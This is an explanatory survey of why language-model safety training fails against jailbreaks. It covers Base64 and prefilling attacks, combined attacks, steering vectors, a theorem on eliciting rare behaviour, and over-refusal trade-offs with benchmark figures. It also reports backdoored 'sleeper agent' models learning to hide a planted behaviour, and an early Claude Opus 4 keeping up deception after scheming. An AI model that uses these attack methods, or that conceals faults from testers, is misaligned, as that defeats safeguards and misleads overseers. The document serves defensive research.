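Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including an unmodified control, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from the two companies' safety tests. To check the idea of competing objectives, they changed single details of an attack. On GPT-4, a prompt that dictated an enthusiastic opening for the reply worked on seven of the 32 requests (22%), but on only two (6%) when the dictated opening was "Hello!". With so few requests, that difference is suggestive at best. The result was clearer for a prompt that forbade the usual refusal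 phrases, which worked on 25% of requests, and on none when they reversed the instructions.

The best evidence for mismatched generalisation came from Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Encoded requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 but only 3% on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't understand them. GPT-4 had learned to understand Base64, but its safety training apparently didn't cover it.

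Combinations of techniques were much more effective. One succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% of requests to Claude. For every request, at least one of the methods worked on each model. Wei and colleagues call this an "adaptive attack", but it came from trying every method on a fixed list. They also tried the three best methods on 317 new requests, and at least one worked on 96% of them for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

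Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data won't remove either cause. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from the original during training, which builds the conflict between safety and the habits of pretraining into the training objective. Each time a model gains an ability, it may also fail to refuse harmful requests that use it. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't read Base64 won't recognise a harmful request written in it.

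Their evidence is indirect, because they couldn't see either company's training data to check which kinds of input it left out. The two causes are also hard to separate, and the strongest attacks exploit both. Later research still uses this two-cause explanation but hasn't settled how much each cause contributes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis, says the specific reasons for failure remain poorly understood, and tries to refine the explanation by looking at the domains that training covers.

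*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model can resist individually, and reports that the results support this explanation. But the success of combined attacks doesn't show which cause was at work, because a combined prompt is less like anything in safety training and may also give the model more reasons to comply.

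### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Qi and colleagues found a more specific weakness. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. For a request x and a harmful response made of tokens h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the probability of the whole response is

P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ | x, h₁) × P(h₃ | x, h₁, h₂) × …

Training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. The model will then almost never start a harmful answer. But if something gets it past the first token, it may continue much as it would have without safety training.

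Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests. The base version, which had no alignment training, gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time. When Qi and colleagues forced the base version to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate dropped to 2.1%. A few opening words were therefore enough to make an unaligned model look almost safe. Qi and colleagues also compared the two versions' predictions for each token of harmful answers, and the predictions differed most over the first few tokens.

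Next they made the aligned model start its reply with the first tokens of a harmful answer, an attack called prefilling. Prefilling five tokens raised the attack success rate from near zero to 42.1%, and prefilling forty raised it to 57.0%. GCG exploits the same weakness less directly, by searching for text that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing.

If shallow training causes these failures, deeper training should reduce them. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. They also included ordinary instructions in the training to keep the model useful. The last attack in the table only changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

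| Attack and set of requests | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The gains against prefilling are the least surprising, since the new examples taught the model to recover from that kind of opening. The other gains are better evidence that depth matters. But GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests, so shallow training can't be the whole explanation. Shallow training also doesn't explain why a model fails to start with a refusal when a request is in Base64, since nobody has forced or optimised the opening of its reply. We still need something like mismatched generalisation to explain that.

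More recent papers mostly confirm the finding. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) repeats the prefilling test on 100 harmful instructions and reports that most current safety methods share the weakness. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. In its own design, the model assesses the request before deciding how to respond, and training then has the most effect around that decision, not at the first token.

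Training plausibly turns out this way because, once a reply has begun "I cannot", a language model can already predict most of the rest of the refusal and so learns little from it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) develops this argument, and *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) similarly traces the problem to training signals that concentrate on early tokens. The 2026 paper adds that an attacker can get the same effect by inserting harmful text partway through a reply. A defence that protects only the opening would not stop this attack.

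How shallow the alignment is depends on the training method, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples used in Direct Preference Optimization. Across three models, the average strength with which training suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe replies was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under the standard method. The models trained with the new order also resisted prefilling better.

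*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and measured the model's internal activity there. This activity differed between harmful and harmless replies, and the difference grew as the reply went on. The difference was much weaker when measured at the words of the reply. This gives some support to the claim that a model can register a request as harmful while complying with it, which matters for the dispute about whether jailbreaks reveal bad values. But inserting the marker may itself prompt the model to reassess the text, and a model can recognise harm without caring about it.

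### A theorem about rare behaviour

Better training might fix any one of these weaknesses, but *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that it can fix all of them. The paper shows, though only under some strong assumptions, that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour the model still has a non-zero probability of producing.

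They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. They then describe the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

We can think of P₋ as a badly behaved writer and P₊ as a well-behaved one. The weight α is the probability that the bad writer is at work before the model has seen a prompt. The theorem assumes that:

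- α is greater than zero, however small.
- After every possible prompt, the bad writer's next sentence has an expected score no higher than γ, which is below zero.
- The two writers never become hard to tell apart. In text by the bad writer, each new sentence adds more than β to log(P₋/P₊) on average, where β is above zero, however much text came before.

Then for any ε above zero, some prompt with a length of

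(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences will bring the model's expected score below γ + ε. In other words, the model will behave almost as badly as the bad writer.

The proof uses the same updating of odds as the character explanation of alignment. After a prompt s, the odds that the bad writer is at work are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Suppose the bad writer produces a prompt of k sentences. On average, the log of P₋(s)/P₊(s) will be more than kβ. At least one such prompt must reach the average, and for that prompt the ratio exceeds e^(kβ). The odds therefore grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, whereas α affects only where they start. Wolf and colleagues also show that the model's expected score differs from the bad writer's by at most

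2 × (1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s)

Choosing k large enough to make this less than ε gives the length in the theorem.

For example, if β = 2, ε = 0.1 and α is one in a million, nine sentences are enough for the attacker to succeed. If training makes the bad writer another million times rarer, 16 are enough.

Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract a "bad writer" from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as the prompt. The original model became disagreeable after about three sentences, close to what they had estimated from the theory. They also estimated β for a version without alignment training and found it was about a fifth as large. Alignment training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger, though they leave this as a conjecture. Developers may also suppress dangerous behaviour much more thoroughly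 than a mild fault like disagreeableness.

The short version of the theorem is false without its assumptions. If every sentence a model writes has a 1% chance of being rude, whatever came before, then rudeness is always possible, but no prompt can raise its probability above 1%. The theorem doesn't apply because this model contains no persistently rude writer. Such a writer, with any fixed weight α, would make long runs of rude sentences far more common than they are in this model.

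Real models are not like this, because earlier text strongly affects what they write next. But they may also lack a component that keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples train a model to return to good behaviour after a bad start, which makes it less realistic to assume such a component exists.

The assumption about β could also fail. The proof treats the user's words as evidence about who is writing the assistant's replies. But a chat model can distinguish the user's words from the assistant's by the markers between turns, and training could teach it that polite assistants often reply to rude users. A rude message would then be about equally likely whether the assistant is polite or rude, so it would hardly change the odds. Wolf and colleagues consider cases in which β shrinks as the text gets longer, and the required length then follows a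 different formula.

Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only a model with fixed weights and no separate input or output filters. It guarantees only one bad sentence, and an attacker may want much more. It also gives no method for finding the prompt without a good imitation of the bad writer, though the experiment suggests that a fine-tuned copy can be good enough. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to rely on making bad behaviour rare, but it doesn't prove that every aligned model can be broken.

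### Whether larger models are more robust

Larger models do better on most tasks, so they may also be harder to attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), later published at the machine learning conference ICML. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The attacks added a string of tokens to the input. The attack success rate was the share of correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones. In classification, it is clear what counts as a failure, and even very small models can do it well.

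Among models without safety training, larger ones were harder to attack on some tasks but not others. When the models had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one less than a fiftieth of its size. Size made no clear difference when the models had to compare the lengths of two words.

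The pattern was more regular in Qwen2.5 chat models, which had received safety training. Howe and colleagues measured how often an attack made these models answer harmful questions they had previously refused, and found that larger models were consistently more robust. The researchers suspect that larger models learn more from the same safety training.

Their experiments with adversarial training are consistent with this. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting inputs to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary inputs. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. Some of this advantage existed before the adversarial training, since larger models that began more robust kept their lead without extending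 it. But larger models needed more computation overall, because each round required more.

Attackers' success rate rose smoothly as they used more compute, even against models with adversarial training. For a model of any given size, doubling both the attacker's and the defender's compute favored the attacker. But attacks required more compute as models grew, and if that trend continues, defending a sufficiently large model could eventually take less compute than attacking it.

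That projection is based on the spam task and one attack method, adding a string to the input. It can't account for attacks that become possible only when a model gains a new ability, as happened with Base64 requests, which GPT-4 could read but GPT-3.5 Turbo could not.

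## Where alignment and robustness pull against each other

Better training and larger models can make attacks harder, but resistance to attacks may conflict with other things developers and users want. Researchers have proposed four such trade-offs. A resistant model may refuse more legitimate requests. A model that distinguishes more sharply between good and bad behaviour may be easier to switch from one to the other. A model that resists hostile retraining may also resist changes by its own developers. A model trained on attacks may learn to recognise tests instead of learning to behave well.

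### Refusing attackers and refusing everyone else

The most familiar side effect of making a model more robust is over-refusal, where it refuses harmless requests. Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. With a threshold of 1, the model refuses 84% of the harmful requests and 16% of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises these figures to 98% and 50%. But if better training moved the centre of the harmful curve to 4, then with a threshold of 2 the model would refuse 98% of the harmful requests and only 2% of the harmless ones.

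A developer can make a model more resistant to attacks by moving its refusal threshold, which makes it less helpful, or by teaching it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which doesn't.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of failure in 21 open models. These are five of their results on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones.

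| Model | Harmless requests refused | Toxic requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate of unsafe answers (r = −0.032). If the models differed only in their thresholds for refusing, those that refused more harmless requests would have given fewer unsafe answers. Airavata did badly on both measures, and Qwen did well on both. Some refusals had little to do with harm. For example, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

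The lack of correlation doesn't rule out a trade-off. With only 21 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.4. The models also differ in how well they recognise harm, which can hide the effect of moving one model's threshold. Most of the models were small, and the toxic requests came from a fixed list that nobody adapted to the model under test.

We can learn more from how the same models respond when something makes them more cautious. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on jailbreak prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. Each was paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic, and translators then put the prompts into Korean.

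| Models and language | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, English | 61.2% | 7.0% |
| Closed, Korean | 65.9% | 11.3% |
| Open, English | 23.2% | 4.6% |
| Open, Korean | 26.5% | 5.9% |

The closed models refused jailbreak prompts 4.7 percentage points more often in Korean than in English, and harmless prompts 4.3 points more often. This looks like a lower threshold for refusing. In the bell-curve picture, the curves for the two kinds of prompt are about 1.8 standard deviations apart in English and 1.6 in Korean, so the models were no better at telling the prompts apart in Korean. This calculation is rough because the percentages are averages over several models. However, for 12 of the 14 models, even the replies that weren't refusals contained less harmful material in Korean.

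The gap between closed and open models has more to do with discrimination, meaning how well a model tells jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. In English, the closed models refused 38 percentage points more of the jailbreak prompts than the open models did, but only 2.4 points more of the harmless ones. For the open models, the curves are just under 1 standard deviation apart. Whatever their developers did, the closed models gained far more resistance for each harmless request they refused.

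Training methods account for some of the remaining over-refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) links it to how training couples harmful and harmless requests, so that a weight update meant for one also affects the other. The experiments used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the paper doesn't claim this coupling is the only cause.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares ways of training models that reason before they answer. R2D led models to refuse many harmful requests, but often increased refusals of harmless ones by a lot too. SafeChain reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave little protection. The paper's own method balanced the two better, though it still caused some over-refusal. *TERM* (2026) reports that, on three models, its defence had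 the strongest jailbreak resistance and the lowest over-refusal of the methods compared. In both papers, the inventors of a method tested it themselves, so the results need independent confirmation.

### A theorem on accuracy and robustness

Better methods can't remove every trade-off of this kind. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple classification task and offered the proof as an explanation for results with image classifiers.

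In their task, the correct label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

A single weak feature predicts the label poorly. But the average of all d weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so if η is 3/√d, the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time. If p is 0.95, a classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely mostly on the weak features.

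Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 2η. This hardly affects the strong feature, but it can move the centre of the weak features from η to −η, which makes them look exactly as they would under the opposite label. The theorem says that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has accuracy under attack of at most

δp/(1 − p)

Some inputs have a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that come from the curve for −1. Ordinary inputs look like this when the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which has probability 1 − p. Attacked inputs look like this when the label is +1 and the strong feature is right, which has probability p. The two groups look identical, so a classifier can get the attacked ones right only by getting the ordinary ones wrong. The attacked ones are p/(1 − p) times as common, so each percentage point of error on ordinary inputs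 can add at most p/(1 − p) points of accuracy under attack.

With p = 0.95, that factor is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. At 95% ordinary accuracy the limit rises to 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

More training data would not remove the conflict, because the conflict is in the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern with real images. Adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when they had few training images, but it reduced accuracy when they used the full datasets.

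Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes don't overlap in this way. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any one pixel value. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the closest test and training pictures from different classes were 0.220 apart, while attackers in such experiments are usually limited to changes of 0.031. After they set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures, the gap was at least three times the usual limit in all four collections they examined.

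They then proved that with such a gap, a classifier can have both perfect accuracy and robustness. Suppose pictures from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each picture the label of the nearest class. Each picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it stays within r of its own class and more than r from the others, so its label can't change.

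Tsipras and colleagues' task has no such gap. Its weak features follow bell curves, which have no end point, so the two classes overlap. The attacker can also move each weak feature by the whole distance between the class averages.

Yang and colleagues' proof shows that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but not how to train one. That classifier needs the distance to every possible picture in each class, which nobody can calculate. The networks they trained still showed a trade-off. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy without an attack and 0% under attack, while one of the best robust methods gave 84.5% and 48.6%.

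They found signs that the training methods were partly responsible. They added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to one robust training method. On pictures of house numbers, ordinary accuracy rose from 92.4% to 95.2% and accuracy under attack from 51.4% to 55.2%. With the same method on CIFAR-10, dropout improved ordinary accuracy but slightly reduced accuracy under attack.

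Neither result transfers directly to chat assistants, because researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts. But identical prompts are at distance 0 under any measure. Suppose the bookshop allows its assistant to discuss a novel's ending with customers who have finished the book. An honest customer and a liar can both type "I've finished it," and the assistant can't tell from that sentence alone which one to help and which to refuse. Like the weak features in the theorem, the claim is useful evidence among ordinary customers but worthless once someone sets out to fake it. The shop would need other information, such as proof that the customer has read the book.

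### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for others to give it opposite ones. To choose good over bad, a model has to represent the difference between them. If that representation is separate from everything else the model knows, an attacker may be able to reverse it without damaging the model's other abilities.

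Their clearest example is model steering. While processing a prompt x, a language model produces an internal state v(x), a long list of numbers. For many kinds of behaviour, researchers have found that the states leading to two different answers differ by roughly the same amount C whatever the prompt:

v₊(x) ≈ v(x) + C

A steering vector is added to a model's internal state to change its answer. West and Aydin use the example of a question that a model could answer in a neutral or a pro-Putin way. Adding the right vector to the state behind the neutral answer produces the pro-Putin one. They argue that in a strongly aligned model, the states behind bad answers form a distinct cluster, so the same vector reliably moves other states into it, while in a weakly aligned model, the clusters for good and bad answers overlap, so the vector often fails to produce a bad answer.

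Steering requires access to a model's internal states, which companies usually don't give to outsiders. West and Aydin also describe an attack that needs only the model's outputs. A well-aligned model will readily correct biased text, and someone could use its corrections to train a second model to do the reverse, adding bias to good answers. This training data improves as the first model gets better at correcting text.

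For jailbreaks, the essay relies on the theorem by Wolf and colleagues and their conjecture that alignment training makes bad behaviour easier to trigger. It contains no measurements of its own and ends with a call for other researchers to formalise and investigate the paradox.

The steering argument assumes that alignment training separates good and bad states more cleanly, and that cleaner separation makes steering easier. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) offers some support for the second assumption. In tests on 36 sets of questions with Llama 2-7B-Chat, steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated inside the model. But Braun compared different behaviours in one model, not more and less aligned versions of it.

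*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no correlation between the distance between the two kinds of state and how well steering worked. This may not contradict Braun, because two clusters with distant centres can still overlap if each is widely spread. The paper also found that deception, hallucination and power-seeking were among the easiest behaviours to steer towards. West and Aydin would expect this, but it could equally be true of models with little alignment training.

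Other findings are evidence against a single internal direction that controls whether a model behaves well or badly. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) extracted internal directions linked to misaligned answers in several subject areas and found little similarity between them. An attacker could still steer a model within one area, but would need more than one shift to reverse its conduct everywhere. The trait-trained model in OpenAI's study became harder to push into bad conduct with hostile role-play. This is the opposite of what the paradox predicts for prompts, though the attack was weak.

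A direct test would take copies of one model saved at successive stages of alignment training and find the smallest shift that makes each give harmful but coherent answers at some fixed rate. If the paradox holds, this shift should shrink as alignment improves. A shift that stayed the same or grew would refute the steering version of the argument. The test would also have to account for how often each copy misbehaves without steering, because an attacker doesn't need to steer a model that already gives harmful answers.

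### Resisting attackers and resisting developers

Developers and attackers both use prompts and further training to change a model's behaviour. Making a model's good behaviour harder for attackers to change may therefore make its faults harder for developers to correct.

The character explanation of alignment gives a rough idea of how much retraining it takes to change a model's character. If each training example multiplied the odds of a new character by 50, a number invented for illustration, two examples would overcome odds of 99 to 1 against it, and four would overcome odds of a million to 1. The amount of retraining therefore grows much more slowly than the odds, and at the same rate whether someone is corrupting the model or repairing it.

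OpenAI's study of beneficial traits suggests that this conflict is avoidable. The trait-trained model resisted harmful prompts but still followed the prompt asking for careful medical advice, a pattern Jagadeesh and colleagues call "selective persistence". The model also did better in new conversations that tested corrigibility, or openness to correction.

But the prompt for careful advice asked the model to do more of what its training had already rewarded. Correction matters most when developers want to change something that training put there by mistake. Frequent refusal may be an example, since the trait-trained model refused far more prompts than the baseline did. Researchers could train both models to refuse less and compare how many examples each needed. If the trait-trained model needed many more, its persistence would also hinder the kind of correction that matters most to developers.

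The corrigibility scores can't settle this either, because they measure how a model responds to correction in a conversation, while retraining changes its weights regardless of what it says about being corrected. The harmful fine-tuning experiment did change the weights, but there was no matching experiment with helpful fine-tuning.

Developers, unlike attackers, can return to a copy saved before the training that made the model persistent, and correct that copy instead. People who legitimately adapt an open model usually have only the released weights, so they would face the same resistance as an attacker.

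### Learning to recognise tests

A model can succeed in adversarial training by behaving well everywhere, or by learning what attack inputs look like and behaving well only on those. Either kind of model would get a perfect score in training, and the two would differ only on inputs that weren't included in training.

In the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiments, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted a bad behaviour in models. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught these models to recognise the behaviour's trigger better, and so to hide the behaviour instead of losing it. This is evidence that adversarial training can fail to remove a hidden fault and make it harder to find. Because the researchers planted the fault themselves, the result does not show that such training creates hidden faults in ordinary models.

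Later evidence on this is mostly indirect. The same survey reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that after an early version of Claude Opus 4 had schemed, it sometimes kept up the deception when testers asked follow-up questions. This is concealment, but it doesn't show that adversarial training caused the behavior.

Lee and colleagues have evidence that a model can recognise an attack without resisting it. They looked at cases with readable reasoning in which a model refused one version of a jailbreak prompt but complied with another. In about a third of these cases, the model identified the attacker's tactic in its reasoning but complied anyway. So these models could already spot many attacks, which is one of the abilities that concealment requires, but they weren't using it to look good on the test, since they failed. Lee and colleagues used another model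 to interpret the reasoning, and they warn that their analysis doesn't establish causes.

The trait-trained model improved less on evaluations built from real conversations. This could mean that it had partly learned to recognise tests, or that the baseline had less room to improve on those evaluations.

Recognising attacks can be useful. If the bookshop's assistant spots a trick and refuses to give away the ending, it has done what the shop wanted. But developers may be misled if they treat that refusal as evidence of how the assistant behaves when nobody seems to be testing it. They can reduce this risk by making training attacks and tests hard to distinguish from ordinary use, so that a model has less to gain from treating them differently.

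### Conflicts of aims and conflicts of method

The goals of helpfulness and resistance to attack conflict only where an honest user and an attacker could send the same words. No training method can separate identical requests, though a developer can collect more information about who is asking. The rest of the over-refusal in current models comes from failing to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. The gap between closed and open models in Lee and colleagues' results suggests that developers can reduce these errors.

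Only part of the alignment paradox follows from the aim of alignment, namely that a model can't reliably choose good over bad without some way of telling them apart. Whether an attacker can reverse that distinction with a single shift in the model's internal states depends on how training arranges those states, and the evidence so far is mixed. The attack of training a second model on an aligned model's corrections is harder to avoid, because it exploits the aligned model's skill at a legitimate task. Better alignment won't prevent it, so companies would have to restrict or monitor how people use the model.

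Persistence and correctability are compatible as aims, since developers want a model to accept their changes and reject an attacker's. But a model may be unable to tell who is changing it. Developers could make their prompts easier to recognize by adding a mark that users can't copy. Retraining has no such mark, because the same examples change the weights in the same way whoever supplies them. The goals of making open models hard to corrupt and easy to adapt therefore conflict.

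A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is neither aligned nor robust. This concealment is a failure of training and testing methods. Better methods can make it less likely, but examples alone can't rule it out, because no finite set of attacks determines how a model will behave on the next one.

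## What a model learns from training on known attacks

Developers train a model on known attacks in the hope that it will also learn to resist attacks they haven't seen. This training usually works well against the attacks it includes. How well it protects against others depends on how varied the training attacks are, and on whether the model has learned to recognise a harmful purpose or only what attacks usually look like.

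### Training on a list and training in a loop

The simplest form of adversarial training uses a fixed list. The bookshop's developers might collect 1,000 prompts that have tricked their assistant into giving away an ending, write a good reply to each, and mix these examples with ordinary conversations so that the assistant stays useful. If the attack prompts are x′₁ to x′ₙ, training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on them small:

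min over θ of (1/n) × [loss(θ, x′₁) + … + loss(θ, x′ₙ)]

The list never changes, even after the model has stopped failing on it.

Robust optimisation replaces the list with a search for new attacks:

min over θ of E[max over x′ in A(x) of loss(θ, x′)]

The part in brackets is the worst-case loss that defines robustness, with A(x) as the set of ways an attacker may rewrite a request x. Developers want weights that keep it small. Nobody can solve this exactly for a language model, so they alternate between attacking and training:

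1. Attack the current model and keep the worst rewriting found for each request.
2. Adjust the weights so that the model behaves well on those rewritings and on ordinary prompts.
3. Attack the adjusted model, and repeat.

Howe and colleagues used a loop of this kind for adversarial training. It has an advantage over a list because the attacks change as the model does. Once the assistant has learned to refuse a customer who casts it as the novelist's editor, the search has to find a different story.

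The result is still robustness only for the set A that the developers searched, and only as far as the search was any good. Let x̂ be the worst rewriting that the search found, and let A* be everything a real attacker could send, including all of A. Then

loss(θ, x̂) ≤ max over A(x) of the loss ≤ max over A*(x) of the loss

Training reduces the left quantity, but the attacker benefits from the right one. The left and middle quantities differ when the search misses attacks that exist, as the text attacks that Carlini and colleagues tested usually did. The middle and right quantities differ when developers leave something out of A. For example, if the search only invents characters for the bookshop's assistant to play, the loss never includes a prompt in Morse code.

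The assistant may still learn to refuse spoilers in Morse code, because training on one kind of prompt changes the weights that process all prompts, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

### The history of a Go program

Researchers tried both methods on programs that play the board game Go, where it is easy to see what went wrong. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human player (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). Amateurs can defeat this opponent, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo. It won by exploiting KataGo's tendency to misjudge whether ring-shaped groups of stones are in danger.

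KataGo's developer responded with something close to a fixed list. He started a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from handwritten positions based on the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the result in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The defended program never lost to the original opponent. But after they trained that opponent further against the defended program, the opponent's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using a slight variation on its old strategy. The extra training took 8% as much computation as the defence. Another opponent won 91% of its games with an unrelated trick that involved getting KataGo to give away two stones.

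In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues then trained KataGo against the latest opponent and trained the opponent against the improved KataGo. The final program could beat all the earlier opponents. But a new opponent that had played no part in these rounds won 81% of its games against the program, after training with less than 5% of the computation spent on the program.

The loop did help: the new opponent won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 steps of search per move, and only 4% when it used 4,096. But the last opponent from the loop still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 steps.

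Most of the successful opponents used the same idea, a ring of stones, and varied its size or the stones inside it. A human player who understands the danger of a ring can handle these variations about equally easily. KataGo apparently learned to deal with particular rings without learning the general principle. It may have trained on too few rings, since finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and they suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make the program fully robust.

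Go should be a favourable case for defenders, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and KataGo already plays far better than people. But language models may have one advantage over KataGo, which had learned only from playing against itself. They have read a great deal about tricks and deception, and could use that to recognise an unfamiliar attack.

### How little protection can spread between attack families

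Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, measured how well a defence for a language model carries over from one attack family to another. They used AlphaSteer, a defence that learns from examples which of the model's internal states to steer towards refusal and which to leave alone.

Chen and colleagues fitted AlphaSteer to a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, using examples from one, two, three and then all six of the well-known attack methods they chose. GCG is the search for optimised strings described earlier. PAIR and TAP repeatedly rewrite a request in response to the target's answers. The scores below measure how harmful the model's answers were, from 0 for a refusal to 100 for a specific and convincing harmful answer.

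| Attacks in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot | Average on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 | 29.2 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 | 29.6 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 | none |

Training directly on GPTFuzz lowered its score much more than transfer from another attack did. Adding AutoDAN to the training data lowered the GPTFuzz score by less than 3 points, and then adding GPTFuzz itself lowered it by another 20 points.

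The averages in the last column aren't quite comparable, because each successive row covers fewer attacks. The first three rows all exclude PAIR, TAP and FewShot from training, and the average for those three attacks fell from 32.8 to 30.8, then 29.6. Training on two extra families therefore helped a little against attacks left out of training, but much less than training on those attacks did.

The table has no row for the undefended model, so we can't tell how much training on GCG alone protected against the other five attacks. PAIR and TAP are similar methods, and training on one might protect well against the other, but both were added to the training data at the same time, so the table can't show whether it does. Chen and colleagues also present these results to motivate their own defence, so they had a reason to pick an example where the existing approach does badly.

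Their alternative is a form of robust optimisation inside the model. They start from an internal state in which the model refuses a harmful request, and simulate a successful jailbreak by adding a steering vector of fixed size in some direction.

The inner step looks for directions that change the model's behaviour and that the current defence handles badly. The outer step trains the defence to push the resulting states back towards refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. Many such directions act like jailbreaks. When Chen and colleagues tried 128 directions on each harmful request, an average of 62 to 94 produced a harmful answer, depending on the model.

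This defence used no jailbreak prompts in training, yet Chen and colleagues report attack success rates mostly below 5% for the same six attack families on three models. The set A is now a set of internal states, which may cover attacks that nobody has written yet. But it is still limited, and a new jailbreak could produce a state unlike any that the inner step simulated.

### Evidence that variety helps

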